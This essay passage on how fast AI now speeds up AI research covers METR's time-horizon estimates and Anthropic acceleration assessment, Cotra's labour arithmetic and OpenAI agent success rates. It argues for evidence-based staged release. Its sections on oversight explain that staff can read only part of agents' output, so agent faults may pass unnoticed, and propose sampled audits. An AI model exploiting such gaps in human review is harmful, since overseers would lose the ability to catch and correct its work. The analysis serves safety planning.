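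These figures are imprecise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier revision, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The revision also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, mainly because the set of tasks had changed.

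Progress is also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. This is some reason to doubt that AI research as a whole is speeding up as much as coding. But it also suggests that AI is improving much faster at producing new versions than at designing tests for them, which is a problem for staged release.

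### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence about a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

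The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much more than this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for what happens next.

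A doubling of progress would require a much larger increase in research work. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that extra computing power and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, one unit each. To double the total from two units to four without a faster increase in computing power, algorithms have to contribute three. If researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally to algorithms, progress there grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of

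$$3^2 = 9$$

Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine for the start of the acceleration. She raises it to about ten for today because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she calls her estimate very uncertain. If the factor is now ten, a two-week internal trial of a research system contains about 20 weeks of research work at the pace before the acceleration.

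EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These success rates don't show how much of OpenAI's research is led by AI.

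Anthropic has proposed measuring that share directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. That implies people still led it in November 2026.

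### Why internal use is already a consequential stage

Most products have little effect until they are released, but a system that does AI research has consequences as soon as staff start using it, because it helps to build later systems. The $3/n$ bound counts a password leak and a bad batch of training examples as one harmful use each, even though the leak harms one customer and the bad batch can affect everyone who uses the next model.

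Harm is also easier to miss here. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents' working hours outnumbered employees' by six to one. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at the company. When staff can read only part of the output, $d$ is small, and a month without a reported incident is weak evidence that the agents did nothing wrong.

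The stages for such a system should therefore depend on what it may change. It might begin by suggesting experiments, then run them on small models, and only later edit the training code of a model that customers will use. Between those steps, staff could check a random sample of its work in full, which would give them a known $d$ for the faults they can recognize. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and those decisions will be harder to make well if the evidence for them comes mostly from the systems under review.

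### Is there time for stages?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that there is time for staged releases. They argue that people and institutions adopt a technology much more slowly than its inventors improve it, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganize around electric motors. On this view, a bank that needs a year to adopt a coding agent loses nothing if the agent's developer spends three months releasing it in stages. Kapoor also told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by models' weaker results on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

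The argument is convincing for careful customers but much weaker for AI companies, which can adopt a new model the day they finish it and have strong reasons to do so. Cotra warns in the subtitle of her essay that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, a staged release lasting several months might end after the important decisions had been made. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow what follows, and he describes an intelligence explosion as far from inevitable.

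Stages lasting weeks can still work for outside release, even at the current pace. A frozen agent doesn't become less safe because a better one exists, although attackers' tools improve and tests of its resistance to them go out of date. The main drawback is that customers have to wait, which a company under pressure from rivals may not accept. OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that a developer can accept delays of a week or two.

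Calendar time is a poor basis for staging the release of internal research systems. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, during which Anthropic, at twice its old pace, would have made 22 weeks' worth of progress. If a company had allowed 30 days between full evaluations before such an acceleration, it would need to cut the limit to 15 to keep the same amount of progress between evaluations. It would do better to tie each stage to the evidence it needs, such as 6,000 clean tasks with the part that changed, and to keep using the old version until it has that evidence for the new one. If the loop produces versions faster than the company can collect the evidence, most of them will never leave the sandbox.
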